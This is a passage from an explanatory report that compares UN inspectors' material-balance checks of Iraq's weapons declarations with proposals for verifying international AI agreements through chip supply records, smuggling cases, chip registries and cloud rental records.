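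According to Iraq, Hussein Kamel ordered the secret destruction in early July 1991. UNMOVIC recorded that Iraq gave inspectors handwritten notes of spoken instructions to destroy all evidence of VX and one of its ingredients. Officials who obeyed would have destroyed the papers that could later have proved the VX was gone.

The remains were not much better evidence. Iraq said it had destroyed about 108 tonnes of parts and tools for making missile engines. Inspectors first tried to count the components, but they dug up far fewer than Iraq had listed. Iraq then said it had dug up and melted most of the missing parts in 1992. The inspectors switched to comparing weights, and when the metal still weighed too little, Iraq said it had dumped the rest, an estimated two tonnes, in rivers. Inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kg of it.

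Iraq also presented 91 metal ingots weighing 89 tonnes in total. Only 24 of them showed signs of engine parts, and the foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time. UNSCOM gave up on the balance and instead asked experts to judge what engines Iraq had been capable of building.

Iraq had also falsified some of the destruction figures. For example, it declared 89 Scud-type missiles destroyed when the true number was 83. UNSCOM (1995) concluded that Iraq had apparently added the extra six to hide undeclared engine and flight tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. Iraq had to account for any missiles it used up in secret tests, and counting them as destroyed kept the total right.

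If the explanation above is correct, Iraq had already used six of the 89 missiles it declared, and deliberately lied about them. An inspector who dug up the remains of the other 83 and compared them with the declaration would have found six missing and could reasonably have feared that Iraq had hidden them, although there were no missiles to find.

Iraq's biological figures changed too often to support a material balance. Iraq had few production records and worked out many of its numbers from memory. It first said it had filled 16 bombs with aflatoxin, then changed this to seven after producing a diary that put the number of bombs destroyed at 157 instead of 166. In July 1998, after laboratories found anthrax on the remains of at least seven warheads, Iraq suggested that it had filled 16 warheads with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin, the reverse of what it had previously declared.

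Officials without records may honestly have had to guess, but inspectors could not use guesses that changed to fit each new piece of evidence. For this reason, UNSCOM had drawn up no overall biological balance and had limited its estimates of missing growth media to the ingredients.

The chemical records overstated some quantities and understated others. For five precursors, the table compares the amount Iraq calculated it should have had left with the amount inspectors destroyed or released for civilian use.

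| Precursor | Expected (tonnes) | Found (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus trichloride | 2,422 | 650 | 1,772 too few |
| Sodium cyanide | 371 | 180 | 191 too few |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 181 | About 211 | About 30 too many |
| Phosphorus oxychloride | 477 | 576 | 99 too many |
| Thionyl chloride | 0 | 282 | 282 too many |

Iraq handed over 282 tonnes of a chemical that, by its own accounting, it had used up, so either its records were wrong or it had acquired more than it declared. Iraq blamed poor records of deliveries, use and losses. Surpluses like this one make that explanation more believable, but they are too small to explain the shortage of phosphorus trichloride, which Iraq attributed to losses from bad storage.

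### What a gap can prove

A gap proves that a declaration is incomplete, because at least one of its figures is wrong or lacks evidence, but not that the missing items still exist. To prove that, inspectors would also need to know that the country had received everything in the purchase records, recorded everything it used, and kept proof of everything it destroyed.

Suppose a country buys a precursor, uses or destroys most of it, and hides none. The inspectors can still find a large gap.

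| | What happened (tonnes) | What inspectors can establish (tonnes) | Reason for the difference | Added to the gap (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 960 | 1,000 | The sales file includes a shipment that never arrived | 40 |
| Still present | 50 | 45 | Some drums have the wrong labels | 5 |
| Used | 690 | 640 | Nobody recorded the failed batches | 50 |
| Destroyed | 220 | 140 | Workers burned some without witnesses | 80 |
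| **Unexplained** | **0** | **175** | | **175** |

The inspectors calculate 1,000 − (45 + 640 + 140) = 175 tonnes. More than a sixth of the purchases appear to be missing, although the country has hidden nothing.

How suspicious such a gap should make inspectors depends on how likely it would be if nothing were hidden. In a country with good records, an honest account would rarely leave so much unexplained. Iraq had destroyed both weapons and records in secret, so its accounts would have had large gaps whether or not it had kept anything. Suppose gaps like those of 2003 were certain if Iraq had hidden weapons and 90 per cent likely if it had not. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then have put the probability of hidden weapons at:

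**1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%**

The growth media evidence of 1995 was much stronger because inspectors had both found a gap and disproved Iraq's explanation that the powder was for hospitals. In 2003 Iraq's main explanation was that it had destroyed the missing items in 1991. Inspectors had often found remains or chemical traces at the places Iraq named, but they usually could not confirm the quantity.

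Iraq was still violating its duty to account for its weapons, but the rule that put the burden of proof on Iraq could not establish what had happened to them.

### The aluminium tubes

Governments also cited new purchases as evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. In 2001 Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and authorities in Jordan intercepted a shipment on its way there. Most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and specialists at the US Department of Energy thought centrifuges were an unlikely use.

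It was reasonable at first to suspect that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges before the Gulf War, and the new ones had to meet tighter tolerances (the permitted variation in size) than a simple rocket seemed to need. But the order showed only what Iraq wanted to buy, and the alloy was suitable for both centrifuges and rockets.

The IAEA asked Iraq for samples, the rocket designs, purchasing records and minutes of the committees that had run the project, and interviewed the staff. It learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that later committees had changed the tolerances as the project struggled. On 7 March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use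 them that way. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed that rockets were the best explanation.

In this case the buyer's internal papers were more informative than the seller's. Iraq could have forged the minutes of a few meetings to support its story, but it would have been much harder to invent a long and rather unsuccessful project in which the designs, samples and staff accounts all agreed. Iraq had still broken import rules by trying to buy the tubes from abroad, because they were on the list of controlled goods, but that was not evidence of a nuclear programme.

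### The Niger papers

The other signal was false from the start. Several governments gave the IAEA copies of papers that appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium between 1999 and 2001. The papers looked like the evidence that had exposed Iraq before, since they came from outside the country and described a sale that Iraq denied.

The IAEA compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government, looking at the format, contents and signatures. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office about eleven years earlier. The IAEA told the Council on 7 March, at the same meeting, that the papers were not authentic.

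A record can be unreliable even if the country under inspection did not write it. The inspectors got these papers from intelligence services rather than from a seller's files, and nobody could trace them to a real transaction. The agency exposed them with the same method it had used on Iraq's declarations.

The forgery did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. The British government said it had other intelligence to support its claim that Iraq had done so, and an inquiry led by Lord Butler defended that claim in 2004. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

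### How open questions became stockpiles

The inspectors had mostly reported open questions, which politicians turned into claims that the weapons existed. On 14 February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief United Nations inspector, discussed about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that the air force document had left unexplained. He warned the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule out that they did.

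Others were less careful. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In February 2003 Colin Powell told the Council that, by a "conservative estimate", Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent.

The anthrax figures lost their qualifications more gradually. UNSCOM calculated that the missing yeast extract was enough to make 26,000 litres, and separately that Iraq might have made at least three times the 8,445 litres it declared. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the United Nations had concluded Iraq had the means to make over 25,000 litres, and that Iraq had not accounted for them. The number had some basis in the inspectors' work, but they were describing missing yeast extract and spare production capacity, and a listener would probably have pictured 25,000 litres of anthrax in storage.

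The inspectors were partly responsible for this. They converted missing ingredients into litres of agent, producing figures that others could easily repeat without the conditions. UNSCOM also wrote that Iraq's failure to settle the main questions, if it occurred, would point to "more ominous explanations" for other gaps. That went further than the evidence, because poor records could have caused both the main gaps and the others.

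Blix came closer to claiming that Iraq still had anthrax. In January 2003 he told the Security Council there were strong indications that Iraq had made more than it declared and had kept some after the date on which it claimed to have destroyed it all, and that this anthrax might still exist. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi scientists later said they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened of him to admit it. If they were telling the truth, the inspectors had been right to reject Iraq's account of the destruction, but the anthrax had been gone for almost twelve years when Blix spoke.

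## Applying the method to AI chips

The method suits AI accelerators better than it suited growth media. Each accelerator is a separate object with a serial number, like a Scud missile, and a few companies design nearly all of them. With the sellers' records, inspectors could probably work out how many chips an AI developer had bought and then ask to see them. A similar comparison has already found one company in Southeast Asia about 50,000 chips short. But inspectors would learn much less from those records about how a developer was using its chips.

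### Why governments might want the count

A government that agreed to slow down AI research, perhaps because AI systems had begun to do much of it themselves, would want to know that its rivals were slowing down too. Counting chips is one way to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, explains why chips are easier to monitor than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a developer could easily hide them. The paper proposes that companies confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for.

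No international agreement of this kind was in force at the start of December 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI systems far more capable than people, has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give each member 120 days to find its large groups of chips, list them and move them to declared sites. Iraq had 15 days for its first declaration. Inspectors would check documents and inventories as well as the sites. When chips crossed a border, the sending and receiving governments would both have to arrange the route, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body, much as exporters and Iraq both had to report shipments after 1996.

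### One chip, from foundry to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators but does not manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chip on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant joins it to stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from three manufacturers. Another company builds the packaged chips into servers, which it sells directly or through resellers to data centre operators.

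*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chip production and sales. Inspectors would compare the registry's entries with foundries' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The table lists other records that ordinary trade should produce.

| Stage | Records | Who holds them | What inspectors could learn |
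|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafer orders, output logs | Foundry, chip designer | The most chips anyone could have made |
| Memory | Orders and deliveries | Memory maker, packager, designer | A separate check on that limit |
| Packaging | Test results, serial numbers | Packager, designer | How many chips worked |
| Server assembly | Chip deliveries, server numbers | Server maker, designer | Which chips went into which server |
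| Sale | Contracts, invoices, payments | Seller, resellers, banks, buyer | Who paid, and who was supposed to use the chips |
| Export | Licences, shipping papers, customs entries | Governments, carriers, seller | The declared destination |
| Operation | Inventories, repair requests | Operator, often the maker too | Whether the chips are still there |

The memory deliveries could set an upper limit on the number of chips made, as precursor supplies did for Iraq's chemical weapons. If each chip of a certain model needs eight stacks of memory and the manufacturers delivered eight million stacks for it, the packagers cannot have made more than a million chips. This limit would be much tighter than UNSCOM's limit for VX, because a packaging plant wastes far less than Iraq's chemists did.

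The operator's inventory is the weakest record in the table because the developer under inspection controls it. Repair requests are better, since a customer that returns a broken chip gives the maker the serial number. But the owner of a smuggled chip has reason not to ask for repairs, and Nvidia says it does not support such chips.

### Few makers, many resellers

Iraq bought from more than 200 major suppliers, whereas an AI developer has to buy most of its chips, directly or indirectly, from Nvidia or a handful of competitors. Huawei, the largest Chinese competitor, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Inspectors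 with access to the files of about a dozen companies could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips.

Some of these companies design chips for their own data centres, though. When Google uses a Google chip, no outside seller has an invoice for it, so inspectors would have to ask the foundry and the memory makers. China is a harder case because one government has authority over both Huawei and the developers that buy from it, and could falsify both sets of records. Inspectors might then turn to foreign parts, as they could have done with the special alloys in Iraq's chemical plants. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

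Rough totals are already public. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an open database of sales, built from financial reports and company disclosures. A second database uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. By that estimate, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. These figures can help check whether a maker's sales records are roughly complete, but they do not show which company owns which chips.

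Sales records can also mislead, because a seller may record where it sent the bill rather than where it sent the chips. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips in those sales never entered the country. Billing in one country and shipping to another is usually legal, but an inspector would need shipping papers as well as invoices to trace the chips.

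The trade is far less concentrated further down the supply chain. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips in China, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Inspectors would have good records of how many chips left the factory, but much poorer records of where a reseller's stock went.

### Chips that disappeared

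Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The smuggling that followed gives some idea of how sellers' records hold up when people try to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the public allegations, most of which no court has tested. The table lists four of them, with some details from the reports discussed below.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | Main evidence |
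|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About 80,000 | Orders too large for the supposed customer to use |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | Imports exceeded the number found at its sites |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | A plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | At least 400 | Payments from China, falsified shipping papers |

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and two others linked to the company. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly on the instructions of two of the accused, and at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors say the men used fake documents and displayed fake equipment to pass audits. Super Micro faces no charges and says the men broke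 its rules.

According to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, the Southeast Asian company could neither store nor use so many servers. Iraq's purchases of growth media were likewise too large for their stated purpose. But if the charges are true, someone senior at the seller was helping the buyer, so the seller's records were not independent. Inspectors who compared them with the buyer's records would have found that the two agreed.

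The audits did not solve this problem either. An auditor who only counts boxes can miss that they contain the wrong equipment, so inspectors would need to verify which chips are inside, at least in a random sample.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the closest thing yet to a material balance for AI chips. Bloomberg, which Epoch AI quotes, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment at its sites equivalent to about 86,000:

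**136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 unexplained**

This does not prove that 50,000 chips went to China. Some might have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, or Nvidia might have finished its count before the last deliveries arrived. Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none were smuggled. Iraq could not produce powder it had already used, but Megaspeed should be able to settle the matter by showing that it has the chips.

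Governments were slow to act on the case. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, and American officials made a check there that June. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company the same month. The United States did not put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist until November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

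In the Janford Realtor case, the payments revealed more than the shipping papers. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the accused allegedly falsified contracts and shipping documents, but that sellers received payment by wire transfer from China. Inspectors had used Iraq's letters of credit in a similar way.

Researchers have also found traces of smuggling without access to any company's files. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips as part of much larger contracts. The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than a thirtieth of what prosecutors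 say reached China in the Super Micro case alone, so public records seem better for showing that smuggling happens than for measuring it.

National trade statistics cover larger amounts but are harder to interpret. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But even honest governments' reports of chemical shipments disagree most of the time, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of smuggling. An importing country may also record where goods were made, while the exporter records only their next stop. Servers made in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures as imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures as exports to China.

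Still, the mismatch is in the direction that smuggling would produce. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from customs, while the exporter in Malaysia does have a reason. In Iraq, inspectors used foreign records to expose a dishonest buyer, but here the buyer's country may have the more accurate figures.

The alleged smuggling routes resemble those Iraq used in the 1980s. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. In a later case, in October 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

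### How much smuggling goes unseen

The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of compute based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Estimates of the true total vary widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made an early estimate for 2024, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI then made a separate estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
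|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The later two estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both drew on the CNAS model. Epoch AI combined two approaches. In one, it started from the known cases and estimated what share of all smuggling they represented. In the other, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which it put at about 200 to 12,000 a year. The two approaches gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

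The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest rates of 25 and 33 per cent. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders. If investigators have found 80 per cent of the smuggled compute, the 300,000 known H100-equivalents imply a total of 375,000. If they have found 10 per cent, the total is three million, before any allowance for false allegations or chips that never arrived.

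Some of the chips that journalists saw on sale in China were probably among those that prosecutors say left the United States, but nobody can tell how many without serial numbers. If investigators could match individual chips, they could use the overlap to estimate how many appear in neither the journalists' reports nor the prosecutors' cases. Inspectors could have done the same with Iraqi and foreign contracts.

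Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. Sellers' records are therefore probably a good guide to what American developers own but a poor guide to what Chinese developers own.

### What sellers have to record

American export law already requires companies to keep many of the records inspectors would want. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended these duties to chip designers, foundries, packaging companies, exporters and data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the American government has not approved or authorised the designer.

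The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the government can add other countries. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter that supplies a foreign data centre is expected to obtain and keep records of the centre's checks on its own customers, partly because Chinese companies have been renting chips in such centres. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping.

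But companies in Singapore and some other countries had been able to buy advanced chips without a licence for more than two years. Inspectors would find no licence files for those sales, just as Britain had none for many of its exports to Iraq. American developers also don't need an export licence to buy chips for an American data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on commercial records for most of the world's AI compute.

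Licences can also overstate what a buyer received, because approved chips may never be delivered. In November 2026 a congressional committee released data showing that the government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the most advanced chip it had licences for.

Importing countries have begun to ask for records of their own. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia shared this information with the United States, the two governments could compare export and import records for the same shipments.

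The US Senate has also passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House of Representatives has yet to approve it. Rewards might be especially useful when a seller's own staff are involved, since a colleague may be the only honest witness.

All these laws serve American export control. An international inspectorate would have no right to the records unless governments agreed to share them. UNSCOM waited years for some governments to answer, even though the Security Council backed it.

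### Registries and location checks

Inspectors in Iraq had to reconstruct sales years afterwards, whereas several proposals would have companies record each chip transfer when it happens. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and having producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. Random audits would check whether the entries were true.

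A registry would make resellers easier to check. If a reseller passed on 500 chips without reporting it, the registry would still list them as the reseller's, and an auditor could ask to see them without first finding the next buyer. But anyone starting a registry today would still have to find the owners of the millions of chips already sold.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to equip chips with a way to detect diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed inspections of facilities, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. These options are far from equal, because a company's statement that its chips are where they should be is another declaration that inspectors would still have to check.

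Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman admits to having no legal background, but the point about audits is a good one, because an operator that knows the date of an audit can move chips out of sight, as Iraq did with its glass production equipment, or borrow chips to cover a shortfall.

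The chip industry has not been a neutral source on whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. At the end of that month Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its chips.

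That announcement came shortly before Congress was due to finish the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the bill would include the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

Nvidia's software may work well with customers that want to keep buying from Nvidia. Tracking chips is much harder when their owner is a government that wants to hide them and has unlimited time to tamper with them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around security features in chips until researchers have made much more progress. Even so, if a chip stopped reporting its location, inspectors would have a serial number to ask about.

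### A balance for 120,000 chips

Suppose suppliers' records show that a developer has bought 120,000 chips. Inspectors count 100,000 at its declared sites, and the developer proves that it scrapped or resold another 4,000:

**120,000 − (100,000 + 4,000) = 16,000 unexplained**

If the records are accurate to within 2 per cent, the true number of purchases could be 2,400 higher or lower, so the gap is between 13,600 and 18,400. This fairly precise range assumes that the inspectors have records from every supplier. The next table shows what happens if they do not.

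| Share of purchases in the records | Chips the developer really bought | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 120,000 | 16,000 |
| 90 per cent | About 133,300 | About 29,300 |
| Two-thirds | 180,000 | 76,000 |

In the second row, the missing records nearly double the gap. The last row is roughly what inspectors would face if a developer had smuggled a third of its chips, the share that Epoch AI estimates for China as a whole. The inspectors would calculate 16,000 in all three cases, so they could not tell from the sum alone which case they faced. They should therefore put more effort into finding missing suppliers than into correcting small errors in the files they have.

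The gap might also be innocent. If the developer buys 8,000 chips a month and takes two months to install them, 16,000 will always be in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors could test this explanation by asking for the shipping papers and going to see the crates. With serial numbers, they could ask about each of the 16,000 chips. If the developer claimed to have resold some of them, their serial numbers should appear in the new owner's inventory.

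Inspectors would also need to know which chip models were missing. The 50,000 chips that Megaspeed could not account for were mostly newer ones, and Epoch AI puts their combined compute at the equivalent of about 111,000 H100s. A developer that hid its newest chips and showed inspectors its oldest would be hiding a larger share of its compute than of its chips.

Even a small percentage error in chip records can matter, because Baker and colleagues consider AI work large-scale if it uses thousands of chips for several months. An error of 2 per cent would amount to 2,400 chips for a developer with 120,000, and 20,000 for a company with a million.

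### The same chip does permitted and restricted work

In Iraq, the type of growth media and the size of the drums showed that hospitals were not the intended users. A chip order contains no similar evidence of how the chips will be used. Suppose an agreement allowed a developer to answer customers' questions and train medical models, but restricted research by AI systems into improving their successors. The developer could do all three on the same chips in the same building, and switch between them within hours. The size of the order would not help much either, because a successful company has an ordinary reason to buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

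Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the developer is using its chips as it says, whether those uses follow the rules, whether it uses any declared chips for something it has not declared, and whether it has any hidden groups of chips. Sellers' records help mainly with the last. A developer that wanted to cheat would presumably try to evade the weakest check, so with sellers' records in place it would do better to misuse chips it had declared.

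Records of chip use exist, but the data centre's operator creates them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple register in which operators list each job, its size and its general purpose. It says an operator could probably falsify this register, for example by making one large job look like several small ones. Iraq's figures for hospital use had the same weakness, but inspectors could compare them with a purchase that made no sense. This check is less useful for chips because chip purchases are usually plausible.

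Inspectors could look at everything the developer buys, since chips need server racks, cooling and networking equipment to run. Orders for networking and storage might help inspectors narrow down what a group of chips is used for, much as the combined orders for Al Furat gave clues to that factory's purpose.

Networking orders would help somewhat in telling whether chips are meant for training or for serving customers. Training a single very large model requires fast, expensive connections between servers, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Chips used to answer customers' questions can often work in smaller groups. If a developer said that 50,000 chips were only for customers but had bought the equipment to join them all into one fast network, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. The developer could reply that it wanted to keep its options open, or that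 its largest models need many chips even to answer questions, and either might be true.

Network orders could not distinguish permitted training from restricted training, since both need the same network. A slower network would not be reassuring either, because much AI research consists of small experiments that each fit on a few servers. A developer could run thousands of them without connecting all its chips. Storage orders would be even less informative, because the files and conversations of millions of users take up a lot of space, as do training data and saved copies of models.

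Networking equipment might be more useful for counting chips than for working out their purpose. If each chip needs one fast connection and suppliers delivered enough equipment to connect 133,000 chips, inspectors would doubt a record of only 120,000, though some of the equipment would be spare. A developer that bought chips through smugglers would also have to keep the matching network orders out of the records. If it didn't, the mismatch could alert inspectors to suppliers missing from their files.

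The lack of evidence about how chips are used matters more under some agreements than others. If an agreement limited the number of chips a developer could own, inspectors could show a violation from supplier records and a count of the chips on site, without knowing what the chips were used for. If it restricted certain kinds of research, they would need evidence from inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They think that governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation, but that many of the technical tools do not exist yet.

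## Applying the method to cloud computing contracts

AI developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. A cloud company has to record what each customer rented in order to bill for it, and it often measures how busy the chips were. Its records could therefore help inspectors estimate how much computing a developer did, which sales records don't show. But large customers often pay for a fixed block of chips whether they use them or not, so their bills may not show how much they used. The cloud company may also own part of the developer, or the two may be the same company.

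### The records of a large rental

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 accelerators from a cloud provider for 90 days. Their contract sets the number of chips, the dates and the price. The provider assigns servers to the developer, and its software logs who connects to them and how heavily they are used. The provider then sends invoices, which the developer pays through a bank.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed using such records to regulate AI. They interviewed cloud companies, read their privacy policies and found that providers already collect most of the information a regulator would want, because they need it for billing, maintenance and catching fraud. They say only that providers keep records for as long as the law or their business requires, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on ordinary practice.

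| Record | Who holds it | What inspectors could learn | Probably kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Provider, developer, sometimes a lender | Number and type of chips, dates, price | Years |
| Reserved capacity | Provider | Which servers the developer could use, and when | Months or years |
| Usage meter | Provider | How busy the chips were | Days or months |
| Invoice | Provider, developer | What the provider charged for | Years |
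| Payment | Both companies and their banks | Who paid | Years |
| Access log | Provider | Which accounts and internet addresses connected | Weeks or months |

Cloud providers probably delete usage readings and access logs first, although these are the best evidence of what happened on the servers. UNSCOM could still find useful invoices and bank records six or seven years after a sale. An inspector who asked about a two-year-old cloud rental would probably get the contract and invoices but no usage readings, unless an agreement had required the provider to save them.

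Heim and colleagues also write that customers can fake much of the information about who they are, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the provider's billing data, such as the type of hardware and the hours of use. Customers could disguise their power use or network traffic only by changing the work itself, which would probably slow it down. Cloud records are therefore likely to be more reliable about quantities than identities. Iraq's suppliers likewise knew what they had sold but often had only a front company's name for the buyer.

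### How independent the provider is

When a customer pays by the hour, the provider and the customer both have a reason to get the hours right. The provider loses money if it records too few, and the customer will complain if it records too many. When a customer reserves a block of chips, the price is the same however much the customer uses them, so neither company loses anything if the usage figures, which inspectors need most, are wrong.

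Some developers, such as Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, so the same company would write both the declaration and the usage records. Comparing the two would be little better than checking Iraq's declarations against Iraq's own files. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as chip delivery records and electricity bills.

Other developers rent from their own investors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. These providers have many other customers, who might leave if they learned that the provider falsified records. But the providers would also lose money if an inspection stopped the developer's work. A small cloud company that earned most of its revenue from one developer might be easier to influence. H+H Metalform, which depended on Iraqi orders and had an Iraqi co-owner, hid the centrifuge experts'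 fees in the prices of its machines.

Iraq's imports also passed through customs offices, whose records neither the buyer nor the seller controlled. A cloud rental creates no customs record. The chips may have crossed a border when the data centre bought them, but a new tenant can start using them without moving any hardware.

Money and data may still cross the border. Banks record the payments, and providers measure the data that goes in and out, sometimes to charge for it. But the amount of data would reveal little, because a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which could easily go unnoticed in a large data centre's ordinary traffic. An engineer could also carry the model out on a disk, much as Stemmler carried centrifuge documents to Baghdad in a bag.

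### Renting restricted chips

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips, but for years did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export.

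One of the customers was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. It gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth up to $100 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer. A seller's file might have shown only an Indonesian company buying chips for its data centre. Inspectors who also had the rental agreement could have compared the dates of the rental and the purchase and seen whom the chips were for.

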